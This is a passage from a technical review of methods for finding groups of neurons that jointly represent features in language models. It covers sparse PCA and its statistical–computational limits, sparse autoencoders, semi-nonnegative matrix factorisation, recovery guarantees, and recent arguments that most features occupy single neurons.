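*Do semidefinite relaxations solve sparse PCA up to the information limit?* (2013) gives the intuition. A covariance that is pure noise has a standard deviation of 1/√n, in units where σ² = 1, whereas a covariance between two members averages θ/m. If θ = 1, m is a tenth of √n and the cutoff is 5/√n, then a noise entry has to be five standard deviations from its mean to survive, and a member entry has to be about as far from its own mean to disappear. Simulations suggested that the method keeps working for larger groups, up to m of order √n,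 and Deshpande and Montanari proved it. Their version has four steps:

1. Split the tokens into two halves, compute a covariance matrix from each, and subtract the noise variance from the diagonals.
2. In the first matrix, set every entry smaller than a cutoff τ/√n to zero, and shrink all the others towards zero by the same amount.
3. Compute the leading eigenvectors of the result, one for each group.
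4. Multiply the second matrix by each eigenvector, and keep the neurons whose entries in the product are large.

The second half of the data serves as a fresh check, because its errors are independent of the errors that influenced the eigenvectors.

In the 10,000-neuron example, suppose each half has 12 million tokens. The correlation between two members of the weak group is then about 3.5 standard errors, well below the 6.07 needed to pass the pairwise test. A cutoff at 3 standard errors removes 99.7 percent of the unrelated pairs but leaves each neuron with about 27 partners by chance. Each member also keeps about six of its nine true partners. The chance partners are scattered across the layer, while the true partners are mostly partners of each other and form a cluster that a leading eigenvector can detect. By a rough calculation, the top eigenvalue of the thresholded matrix would be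 6 or 7 standard errors with the group present and 4 or 5 without it. So 24 million tokens in total should be enough, compared with 37 million for the pairwise test.

Deshpande and Montanari guarantee success when n is at least a constant times s²·r·log(p/s²), where r is the number of groups and s is the number of neurons that belong to any of them. This result has two limitations for language models. The algorithm recovers the combined membership of all the groups, but not which neurons belong together. The proof also requires s² to be less than p/e, which for 10,000 neurons allows at most 60 neurons across all groups. If thousands of features have groups, most of the layer's neurons could belong to at least one, and the guarantee would not apply. The pairwise test is less limited in this respect, because as long as the groups share no neurons, their pairs form separate clusters, however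 many groups there are.

### Groups whose members all rise together

A researcher may know the signs of the entries of v but not how many are zero. If a feature raises the activation of every neuron in its group, no entry of v is negative. *Non-negative PCA* looks for the direction of largest variance among vectors with no negative entries. Finding this direction exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method works for every matrix. But Montanari and Richard (2014), in *Non-negative Principal Component Analysis*, showed that when the data follow the spiked model, a fast algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best solution.

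The algorithm adapts the standard way of computing a leading eigenvector, which is to repeatedly multiply a vector by the data matrix and its transpose. Montanari and Richard start from a vector of ones. In each round, before multiplying, they set the negative entries to zero and rescale the vector. They also subtract a multiple of the previous round's result, which makes it possible to calculate exactly how accurate the estimate will be after any number of rounds.

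The knowledge of signs lowers the threshold from √γ to √(γ/2). For groups that are small compared with the layer, the squared overlap above the threshold is

(1 − γ/(2θ²)) / (1 + γ/(2θ)),

which is the formula for PCA with γ replaced by γ/2. Knowing the signs is therefore worth as much as doubling the number of tokens. There is a simple reason for the factor of two: the errors in an estimated eigenvector are negative about as often as positive, so removing the negative entries removes about half of the noise. The weak group would need 50 million tokens instead of 100 million. That is still more than the pairwise test needs, because non-negative PCA makes no direct use of the group's small size.

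The assumption about signs is doubtful in gated layers, where large activations are positive about as often as negative. The method also works if the researcher knows in advance which members go up and which go down, but that is part of what the researcher is trying to find out. Splitting each neuron into a positive and a negative unit would make every activation non-negative, but would also double p and therefore the number of tokens needed. Montanari and Richard analyse a single spike and leave multiple spikes for later work.

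### Why fast searches need more tokens

For the weak group of ten, the exhaustive search needs about a tenth as many tokens as the pairwise test. Theorists call this kind of difference a *statistical–computational gap*, meaning that the data contain enough information to find the group, but no known fast algorithm can find it.

Theorists usually state the gap for a fixed θ, which makes it a factor of about m. A larger group then spreads the same extra variance over more neurons, so each pair's correlation falls to about θ/m, and the pairwise test needs n > 4m² ln p/θ². Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, showed that the best possible test needs only on the order of m log p/θ² tokens. Amini and Wainwright proved that no method can identify the members from substantially fewer.

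Semidefinite programming has not closed this gap, though it once seemed that it might. It replaces the search over groups with a search over a larger, smoother set of matrices, which a computer can do efficiently. If the best matrix has rank one, it gives the direction v directly, and Amini and Wainwright proved that in this case n of order m log p is enough. But *Do semidefinite relaxations solve sparse PCA up to the information limit?* showed that the best matrix does not have rank one when n is below order m². Berthet and Rigollet found that a test based on semidefinite programming works for n of order m² log p/θ², which is no better than the pairwise test apart from constants.

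They also gave a reason, based on the *planted clique problem*, to think that every fast test has this limit. The problem starts with a graph of N points in which each pair is connected with probability one half. The task is to tell whether someone has then chosen k of the points and connected them all to each other, making a clique. Checking every set of k points works once k exceeds about 2 log₂ N, or 27 for a graph of 10,000 points. But the known fast algorithms need k to be at least of order √N, which is 100 for that graph.

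Berthet and Rigollet turn a graph into a dataset for sparse PCA. They pick some points at random to serve as samples and others to serve as variables. An entry of the dataset is +1 if the graph connects the sample to the variable and −1 if it does not. They then flip all the signs in a sample with probability one half, and add some random variables. The result is independent noise unless the graph contains a planted clique. In that case, a few of the samples and a few of the variables come from the clique, and those variables all have the same value within each of those samples. A rare feature that shifts a small group of neurons on the tokens where it is active produces a very similar pattern. A fast test that found such groups with substantially fewer than m²/θ² samples would also detect planted cliques far smaller than √N. Wang, Berthet and Samworth (2014), in *Statistical and computational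 trade-offs in estimation of sparse principal components*, based a similar limit on the weaker assumption that no fast algorithm can identify the whole clique.

Work from 2026 has left this picture largely in place. In September, Kunisky and Mao (2026) reported an algorithm that finds cliques of about 0.33√N points in roughly the time needed to multiply two N by N matrices, in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*. The best earlier algorithm of comparable speed needed cliques of 0.61√N points. With more computation, they can reach smaller multiples of √N, but they know of no polynomial-time algorithm for cliques of a lower order than √N. For sparse PCA itself, *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* addresses both running time and data in which contamination creates a dominant direction that is not sparse.

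The evidence that the gap is real is still indirect. Much of it comes from the low-degree method, which checks whether any low-degree polynomial in the data can distinguish signal from noise. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) explains that the method depends on a conjecture that, for many natural problems, such polynomials are as powerful as any efficient algorithm. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) gives a problem where the method's prediction is wrong.

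Even if the conjecture about cliques is true, searching for small groups of neurons can still be practical. The reduction by Berthet and Rigollet assumes fewer samples than variables, whereas a researcher studying a language model can have thousands of tokens per neuron. It also assumes that the group grows with the sample. Berthet and Rigollet point out that exhaustive search takes polynomial time when the group size is fixed, and for groups of three it is practical. For groups of ten, fast methods need about ten times as many tokens as exhaustive search would, but a researcher can often get them by running more text through the model. This becomes expensive for rare features, whose groups already need billions of tokens.

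### Looking for small groups in trained networks

All these methods assume that small groups exist. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) provide some of the most direct evidence in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, where they searched for such groups using labelled text instead of covariances. They studied seven models from EleutherAI's Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and more than 100 features, including the language of a passage, parts of speech, facts about people and particular compound words. For each feature and each MLP layer, they trained a linear classifier, or *probe*, that could use the activations of at most k neurons, and measured how well it recognised the feature in new text. By varying k, they could tell whether one neuron was enough or several had to be combined.

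Choosing the best k neurons is another combinatorial search, but labels make it much easier. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between text with and without the feature. For small k, they then used an optimisation method that can guarantee the best choice among these neurons. For larger k, they started with many neurons and repeatedly dropped those with the smallest weights.

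In the early layers, they found features that the model represented with small combinations of polysemantic neurons. Their main example is the phrase "social security". Each of these neurons responds to many unrelated phrases, but a weighted sum of several can identify this one. Patterns in the weights suggested that the first quarter of the MLP layers used much more superposition than the rest. In the middle layers, single neurons seemed to represent broader properties, such as whether the text was Python code, though the researchers could not establish this conclusively. In larger models, features on average needed fewer neurons.

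These results support the idea of small groups, but a good probe with k neurons does not show that a group has exactly k members, because the feature may also shift neurons that the probe does not need. What a probe detects also depends on the labelled text. Gurnee and colleagues note that a probe trained to separate politicians' names from random words may only have learned to recognise people's names.

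The labels also made these groups far easier to find than they would be from a covariance. If a feature shifts a neuron by σ and the researcher knows which tokens have the feature, about 20 of those tokens are enough for the change in the neuron's average to stand out among 10,000 neurons. Without labels, the pairwise test needs 37 million tokens when q = 0.001, about 37,000 of which have the feature. A specific two-word phrase would usually be much rarer. If it occurred once in 100,000 tokens, the pairwise test would need about 590 million tokens for a shift of 5σ, and 370 billion for a shift of σ. Early-layer phrases are good evidence that small groups exist, but they are among the hardest features to find without labels.

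Other researchers have grouped neurons without labels, for different purposes. *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) divides an MLP layer into blocks so that the model can skip most of them on any given input. One version counts how often each pair of neurons is active together and splits the resulting graph into blocks of equal size. The models kept most of their accuracy while using a minority of each layer's neurons, so co-activation has enough structure to help save computation. But the method puts every neuron in exactly one block and fixes the block size in advance, so a block need not match a group of neurons that share a feature.

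Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, search for sets of neurons whose joint on/off pattern influences a network's output. They build each set one neuron at a time and estimate the combined influence of all the larger sets that contain it. If that total is too small, they discard all of those larger sets without testing them individually. The method treats neurons that always switch on and off together as redundant, so it filters out much of the shared variation that a covariance search is designed to find. Reing and colleagues still record these redundancies because they consider them informative.

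## The case for sparse dictionary methods

Eigenvectors and searches for small groups work best when a layer has only a few groups. If the layer represents thousands of features, many neurons will belong to several groups at once, and a search for one group has to treat the others as correlated noise. Sparse dictionary methods therefore fit all the groups together, on the assumption that only a few features are active on any one token. Each activation vector should then be a sum of a few directions from a long list, or *dictionary*. Finding both the directions and the sums from the data alone is called *dictionary learning*.

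### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary by gradient descent. Let x be the vector of p neuron activations on one token, and let the SAE have K hidden units. Researchers call these units *latents*, which avoids confusion with the model's own neurons. The SAE computes a value fⱼ for each latent, then rebuilds the activations:

fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ·(x − b) + cⱼ)

x̂ = b + Σⱼ fⱼ·dⱼ

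The encoder vector eⱼ and the bias cⱼ determine when latent j is active. The decoder column dⱼ, a vector of length one, is the direction that the latent adds, and b is a baseline. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + β·Σⱼ fⱼ

averaged over tokens. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the *L1 penalty*, makes every active latent costly, so most latents are zero on most tokens. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses almost the same encoder and decoder.

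Each decoder column of an SAE trained on neuron activations has one entry per neuron, so it describes a group of neurons. In the simple model, where a feature adds a to each of m neurons, the ideal column is the spike direction v, and the ideal latent has the value a√m when the feature is active. Groups can overlap because two columns can have nonzero entries for the same neuron. However, the L1 penalty applies only to the latents' values, so a column can have nonzero entries for every neuron in the layer, and the researcher has to choose a cutoff for group membership.

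### What sparsity adds to covariance

A small example shows why the penalty helps. Suppose one feature shifts neurons 1, 2 and 3, another shifts neurons 3, 4 and 5, and the two are equally strong and independent. The leading eigenvectors of the covariance are then proportional to (1, 1, 2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, −1, −1). Neither eigenvector matches either group, and the first makes all five neurons look like one group.

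On most tokens where either feature is active, though, the other is not. The activations then move along (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), and a dictionary with those two directions reconstructs each token with one latent. A dictionary made from the eigenvectors, with both signs of the second included, also reconstructs these tokens perfectly, but it needs two latents and its L1 penalty is 39 percent higher. The eigenvectors have the lower penalty only on tokens where both features are active. If that were just over half of the tokens with either feature, the eigenvectors would have the lower total penalty, and the method would favor them over the features' own directions. This is one way that co-occurring features cause errors.

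The covariance averages over tokens, so it loses which neurons were active together on each token. For p neurons, it also has only p orthogonal eigenvectors, whereas a dictionary can have K > p directions. Infinitely many weighted sums of those K directions then reproduce any given activation vector. Sparsity makes it possible to choose among them, although finding the sparsest sum exactly is NP-hard in general.

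### Decomposing a layer of 512 neurons

In October 2023, Trenton Bricken, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which set the pattern for later work. Other researchers were developing the same idea independently. The Anthropic team trained a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons, then trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and the team analyzed one with 4,096 most closely.

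They had tried classical dictionary learning first, but had problems with overfitting. SAEs also scale easily to billions of tokens. Another concern was that a classical algorithm might be too powerful and recover features that the model itself can't read. An SAE's encoder is about as simple as an MLP layer, so the model should be able to extract the same features the encoder does.

One latent responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98 percent of those on which its value is above 5. No single neuron responds as specifically to Arabic script, and the neuron whose activations correlate best with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. In the latent's decoder column, 27 neurons have entries with an absolute value of at least 0.1. The three largest by absolute value are negative,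 so the feature lowers those three neurons' activations.

It is less clear that these 27 neurons form a group with a definite boundary. A random unit vector in 512 dimensions would have about 12 entries above 0.1. The Arabic column is more concentrated, but its 27 entries would account for only 27 percent of its squared length if each were exactly 0.1. The published figures do not show a gap between members and non-members like the one in the simple model with ten neurons.

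There is better evidence that the direction as a whole is meaningful. Subtracting the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, although the SAE's training had used no information about the model's output. An SAE trained on a second transformer with a different random initialization had a latent whose activity had a 0.91 correlation with that of the original latent. But latents did not match properties of the text one to one, since other latents in the same dictionary also responded to Arabic, including one that was active on the prefix "al-" where the main latent was not. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of dictionary quality and found none that satisfied them.

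Later researchers applied SAEs to much larger models and changed how they enforced sparsity. The L1 penalty systematically makes latent values too small. *TopK* SAEs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the largest latents on each token and setting the rest to zero. More importantly for finding neuron groups, many later SAEs reconstruct the residual stream or the MLP layer's output instead of the neurons' activations, and transcoders predict the MLP layer's output from its input. A direction in the residual stream does not determine a neuron group, because many combinations of neurons can add the same vector. High scores on common evaluations can also be misleading. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several of these evaluations.

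### Factorising activations into neuron groups

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2026), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, return to the neurons themselves. They record the activations on n tokens in a p by n matrix A and use *semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation* (SNMF) to approximate it as

A ≈ ZY.

Each of the K columns of Z is a feature, with one entry per neuron. Each column of Y gives the strength of each feature on one token. The entries of Y cannot be negative, so features can only add to one another, but the entries of Z can be positive or negative. Ordinary nonnegative factorisation would not suit gated neurons because it allows no negative entries in either matrix.

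The algorithm starts from random matrices and alternates between two updates. With Y fixed, the best Z is the solution of a least-squares problem,

Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + εI)⁻¹,

where ε is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. With Z fixed, the algorithm multiplies each entry of Y by a positive factor:

Y ← Y ⊙ √( ([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y) ).

Here ⊙, the division and the square root apply entry by entry, and [·]₊ and [·]₋ keep the magnitudes of a matrix's positive and negative entries, respectively. If the current reconstruction has too little of a feature on some token, the factor is above 1 and the entry grows; if it has too much, the entry shrinks. The factor equals 1 when ZᵀA = ZᵀZY, the condition for the least-squares error to stop changing. Because the factor is never negative, Y stays nonnegative.

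After each step, the algorithm keeps the 1 percent of entries with the largest absolute values in each column of Z and sets the rest to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, that leaves 143 neurons per column. This step limits the number of neurons per feature, much as sparse PCA does, whereas an SAE limits the number of features per token. Each column then gives a list of neurons with weights, and multiplying it by the down projection gives the vector that the group adds to the residual stream.

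However, the list has a fixed length, so the method does not estimate group size. The researchers chose 1 percent over 5 and 10 percent because of its overall results on Llama. The 1 percent setting was best at all five layers in steering tests, but 10 percent scored higher at four of the six layers in tests of whether features detect concepts.

### Steering with neuron groups

Shafran and colleagues tested SNMF with 100 to 400 features on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. They trained it on only 200 sentences, written by the language model GPT-4o-mini to illustrate 20 concepts. To test detection, they had GPT-4o-mini describe each feature from the text that activated it most, then write five sentences that fitted the description and five that did not. More than three quarters of the features responded more strongly to the fitting sentences. SNMF did about as well as the large public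 SAEs for the same models, and better than SAEs with 100 latents trained on the same 200 sentences.

In the causal comparison, the model continued the words "I think that" while a feature or its negative was amplified at one of seven strengths. Eight continuations were sampled for each combination of sign and strength. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 on how well they expressed the concept and how fluent they were, and the best combination set the feature's score. SNMF beat both kinds of SAE at every layer tested. It often matched or beat *difference-in-means*, a supervised method that takes the difference between the average activation vectors of 72 sentences with the concept and 72 without it. The absolute scores were modest. Among the Llama layers in the main comparison, SNMF's best average for concept and fluency combined was 0.45.

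These comparisons favour SNMF in some respects. The public SAEs were represented by 100 latents picked at random from large dictionaries, while the SNMF features came from text written around 20 clear concepts. The small SAEs were trained on that same text, but Shafran and colleagues report that training was unstable with so little data, even after they trained 252 of them. The experiment therefore shows that SNMF works well with very little text, but it is weaker evidence about which method would work better with a lot of text.

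The choice of text also makes the groups easier to find, because each concept appears in 5 percent of the sentences, far more often than most concepts do in ordinary text. In the simple model of one feature in noise, making a feature 50 times as frequent cuts the number of tokens needed by a factor of about 2,500. A researcher who does not know which concepts to look for cannot choose text this way.

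Shafran and colleagues leave dictionaries of thousands of features to future work. Memory is one obstacle, because Y has a column for every token. *DUNE* (2026) had to limit its SNMF baseline to 400,000 tokens to fit on a GPU. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, finds that SNMF is competitive with SAEs at small scale and that systematic comparisons at large scale are still scarce.

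### Neurons that related features share

SNMF also shows most clearly how groups overlap. Shafran and colleagues found features in GPT-2 for each day of the week, using sentences about units of time. The seven groups shared a core of neurons, and each also had some of its own. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the other days.

They then amplified these sets separately in GPT-2 Large and measured how the model's scores for the names of the days changed. Amplifying the core raised all seven scores by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the scores of other days in 40 of 42 cases. The model therefore seems to represent "Monday" by combining neurons for weekday names in general with neurons that distinguish Monday from the rest. A search for strong covariances would tend to find the core first,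 because it is active whenever any of the seven features is.

To look for such hierarchies more widely, they applied SNMF again to the features it had found, which merges specific features into broader "parents". Their test set had 873 sentences about 50 common nouns and the parts or members of the things they name. In Llama, 46 percent of the tokens that the specific features promoted most were also among the top 50 that their parent promoted, compared with 5 percent for features paired at random. In Gemma the figures were 37 percent and zero. The researchers conclude that the hierarchy belongs to the model and is not an artefact of the method. The comparison with random pairs does not fully establish this, because the second factorisation builds parents to reconstruct the specific features, so some similarity in their effects is expected anyway.

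### When recovery is guaranteed

None of these experiments can show that a method finds the true groups, because nobody knows what the true groups are. Mathematicians can answer the question for artificial data in which each activation vector is a sum of k directions from a dictionary of K. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, and Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, prove guarantees for special-purpose algorithms. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study the directions that minimise an SAE's reconstruction error. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, study the training of an SAE. Their main assumptions differ considerably:

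| Result | Number of features K | Features active per token | How features occur together | Overlap between directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and colleagues | p | Up to about √p | Independently | Any, if no direction is a combination of the others |
| Arora, Ge and Moitra | Can exceed p | Up to about √p/(μ log p) | Any three at most a constant factor more often than by chance | Inner products of at most μ/√p |
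| Cui and colleagues | Exceeds p | Almost never more than one | Independently | No positive inner products |
| Chen and colleagues | Exceeds p | A fixed number | Any two very rarely | Random directions, so nearly at right angles |

Spielman and colleagues assume that each feature is zero on most tokens. A mixture of two features is nonzero on more tokens than either feature alone, so the weighted sums of neuron activations that are zero most often are the features themselves. With p neurons and no noise, on the order of p log p tokens are enough to determine the features uniquely, apart from their order and scale. Their efficient algorithm needs on the order of p² log² p tokens. For 10,000 neurons, ignoring constants, that is about 92,000 tokens for uniqueness and 8.5 billion for the algorithm.

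Arora, Ge and Moitra allow both Gaussian noise and more features than neurons. Their algorithm compares pairs of tokens. If two tokens share no feature, the inner product of their activation vectors is small, because all the feature directions are nearly at right angles. A large inner product therefore means a shared feature. The algorithm links such tokens, finds the overlapping clusters that correspond to single features, and uses PCA to find the direction of largest variance within each cluster. PCA works well here because the feature is active on every token in the cluster.

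The limit on inner products is strict for small neuron groups. If two groups of ten share one neuron and their features push it the same way, their directions have an inner product of 0.1. In a layer of 10,000 neurons this means μ = 10, and the formula then allows only about one active feature per token, before multiplying by an unspecified small constant. The theorem also assumes that an active feature's value averages zero, which rules out simple on/off features. Arora, Ge and Moitra have another theorem without that condition, but it recovers the directions only approximately. For these groups, its error would be of order 0.3 even with one active feature per token.

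These guarantees do not cover SAEs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that researchers know little about whether SAEs learn dictionaries that meet such conditions. It also argues that an SAE's encoder is too simple to find the sparse sums that the theorems are about. Bricken and colleagues saw this simplicity as an advantage because they wanted a method no more powerful than the model.

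Cui and colleagues study an SAE with no biases or L1 penalty and the same weights in the encoder and decoder. As features become extremely rare, the best possible SAE recovers them exactly, and this solution is unique if the SAE has one latent per feature. This happens because almost every token with any feature has only one. When a token has several features, they can cancel. For example, if one number stores two features with opposite signs and their values are 1.0 and 0.8, the SAE outputs 0.2 for the first and zero for the second. Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to dimensions that many features share, which improved interpretability in their experiments.

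Requiring that no two directions have a positive inner product rules out any two groups whose only shared neuron moves the same way for both. It also limits the size of the dictionary, because at most 2p directions in p dimensions can have pairwise inner products of zero or less. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries well above that limit, with up to 256 times as many latents as neurons.

### Matching a latent's activity to a feature's frequency

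Chen and colleagues noticed in experiments on synthetic data that a latent reliably learns a feature only if it is active about as often as the feature. Their algorithm, *Group Bias Adaptation*, therefore replaces the sparsity penalty with target activation rates. It divides the latents into sets with different targets, by default ten sets from 10 percent of tokens down to 0.01 percent. Gradient descent trains the directions but not the biases. The algorithm regularly lowers the bias of any latent that is active more often than its target and raises the bias of any that is almost never active.

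The theorem covers a simpler version in which all latents have the same target rate r. Each of K features has a random Gaussian direction, and each token has exactly s features of equal strength, so a feature's frequency is q = s/K. For large s and up to logarithmic factors, training recovers every feature if

q ≲ r ≲ min(√q, p·q).

If r is too low, the latent misses many of the tokens that have the feature. If it is too high, other features dominate what the latent learns. The range of r that avoids both problems narrows as the number of features per neuron increases.

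In one synthetic test, half the data points had 3 active features and the other half had 20. Group Bias Adaptation recovered all 128 features. A TopK SAE recovered 98 percent when it kept 20 latents per data point, but only 24 percent when it kept 30. Group Bias Adaptation's target rates still have to cover the true frequency, and with badly chosen rates it recovered 4 percent of the features.

The theorem's conditions imply that the number of latents must be of order K³ or more for K features, because at least one latent must start close to each feature by chance. For 100,000 features, K³ is 10¹⁵. The synthetic tests succeeded with far fewer latents, so the requirement probably reflects the method of proof. But the theorem does not apply to the SAEs that researchers train, including the ones with 66,000 latents in the same paper.

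### Where language models break the assumptions

The assumptions that language models violate most plainly are those about how features occur together. For example, every token about Python code is also about programming. The full version of the theorem by Chen and colleagues requires that, among tokens with one feature, the share that also have any given second feature is much smaller than 1/√K. With K = 100,000 features, that is well under 0.3 percent. Arora, Ge and Moitra allow more overlap, but if a feature active on one token in 10,000 always occurs with one active on one token in 100, the two already occur together 100 times as often as chance would predict.

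The directions are not random either. The weekday groups share a core of neurons, so their directions should have clearly positive inner products. A random Gaussian direction has a nonzero entry for every neuron, so the theorem by Chen and colleagues describes features whose groups each contain the whole layer rather than a small set of neurons.

The number of active features may be too large as well. Chen and colleagues tested seven kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, with between 305 and 469 latents active per token. These counts may differ from the true number of active features, because researchers partly choose them and one feature may use several latents. But if the true number is anywhere near that range, it exceeds √p even for a layer of 10,000 neurons, and far exceeds the limit of one in the result by Cui and colleagues.

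In reply to the objection about Gaussian directions, Chen and colleagues say that the assumption gives clean bounds, that extending the proof is difficult, and that the same pattern appears in synthetic data with directions drawn uniformly from a sphere. This test is weak because scaling Gaussian directions to length one produces the same uniform distribution. They also point to results on real models, where their method scored best on four of nine measures in a standard set of SAE tests. An earlier version of the paper, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), proves that the data determine the features even when their number is unknown, but it also assumes that features rarely occur together.

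Their consistency test on Qwen2.5-1.5B shows more directly how well the guarantee applies to a real model. They trained SAEs on the same data from six random starting points and counted the latents with a close match in another run. Only 0.37 percent of latents had one for Group Bias Adaptation and 0.32 percent for TopK, or about 240 and 210 out of 66,000. SAEs with an L1 penalty were usually more consistent than both. If two runs had each recovered every feature, every feature would have produced at least one matching latent. So either the layer has no more than about 240 features, which is hard to believe, or the runs did not reliably recover most of them.

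## The case that most features need no group

The methods described so far are useful only if models often spread a feature over several neurons. In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that models rarely do this and that most features have a neuron of their own. If so, researchers can study neurons directly, and there are few groups to find in an activation covariance. Researchers interpreted early image networks by studying individual neurons, but many moved on to learned dictionaries after finding polysemantic neurons. Arora and colleagues helped reopen the question for language models in January 2026, when they showed that a model's computations can be described about as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE latents.

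### One main job per neuron

Cammarata explains most polysemantic neurons without superposition. On this account, neurons develop by *recursive generalization*, adding new inputs related to ones they already respond to. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who examined only the trained neuron could easily mistake these inputs for an arbitrary mixture.

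Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Cammarata and Chris Olah once found a circuit in it where a car feature seemed to be spread over several dog neurons, and this became a standard example of superposition. Cammarata now reports that nothing later in the network uses that combination. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things.

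For language models, the main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The audits treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. Roughly 90 percent of these units had one main job, 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how weak an activation the auditor counts and on what the auditor regards as one job. For example, one neuron activates strongly for the Titanic and more weakly for other voyages and steam engines.

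*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) reports more systematic measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each MLP layer in such a model is divided into many small MLPs, called experts. A router selects a few experts for each token, and one shared expert is always active. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the selected experts to zero raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9 percent.

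They then traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and sorted these connections into *modes*, or distinct roles. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, although some were polysemantic. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons. Given a neuron's description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random passages with 95 percent accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations well enough to repair 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

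These tests show that a neuron usually has one function or a few, which leaves open how many neurons a feature usually has. Suppose a feature for Texas shifts five neurons that do nothing else. Each neuron would have one mode and an accurate short description, but the five would still form a group that a covariance search could find. The "Texas" cluster that Arora and colleagues sorted by hand may be a real example. Evidence for single-purpose neurons therefore counts mainly against groups that arise from superposition.

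### Reading neurons by their outputs

Shone and Dunlap argue that some neurons look polysemantic only because researchers study what activates them rather than what they contribute. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes the token "John" in two unrelated contexts, text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

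Their results on facts are more relevant to groups. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. These neurons form a group if the fact itself counts as a feature, because several of them respond to it together. But if the related concepts are the features, each can have its own neuron, and the fact is a combination of features. Activation statistics alone may not show which description is right, because the neurons would vary together either way.

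Single neurons are also useful in practice. In their companion piece, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### The cost of interference

Theory offers a separate argument. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The claim concerns well-trained models with little spare capacity, since a model with plenty of room has no need for superposition anywhere. Linsefors gives four reasons:

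- Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.
- The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Gemma 3 4B, for instance, it has 2,560 dimensions, while each MLP layer has 10,240 neurons.
- Correcting the errors from interference would probably cost more than it gained.
- VPD, a method from the interpretability company Goodfire that divides a model's weights into components, finds fewer active MLP components than there are neurons.

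A rough calculation shows how serious interference could be for neuron groups. Suppose a layer of 10,000 neurons stores 100,000 features, of which 300 are active on each token. Each feature has a random group of ten neurons and, when active, pushes each of them up or down by the same amount. The next layer reads a feature by adding up its ten neurons' activations, with the right signs, and treats the feature as active if the total reaches half its normal value. Other active features push those ten neurons about three times in all. That is rarely enough to make an inactive feature appear active, but with so many features, it would happen to about 590 of them on a typical token, almost twice the number that really are active.

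Much larger groups would still produce about 190 false readings, because bigger groups overlap more. But if only 100 features were active at once, groups of ten would produce only about 11 false readings. The argument's strength therefore depends on how many features are active at once, which nobody knows. The argument also does not rule out groups that arise without superposition.

### Transcoder features that match single neurons

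Shabalin and Piotrowski tested the single-neuron view by comparing neurons with transcoder latents, and found that many latents closely matched a single neuron. A latent's encoder vector reads the MLP layer's input, and its decoder vector adds to the layer's output. We would not expect such matches if transcoders mostly recovered features that the layer spreads over several neurons.

To make this comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski needed one input direction for each neuron, but a gated neuron has two weight vectors, one for the gate g and one for the linear part u. When g is large and positive and u is similar in size, the activation is most sensitive to the sum of the two weight vectors if u is positive, and to their difference if u is negative. Each of a neuron's two signed units therefore has its own input and output direction.

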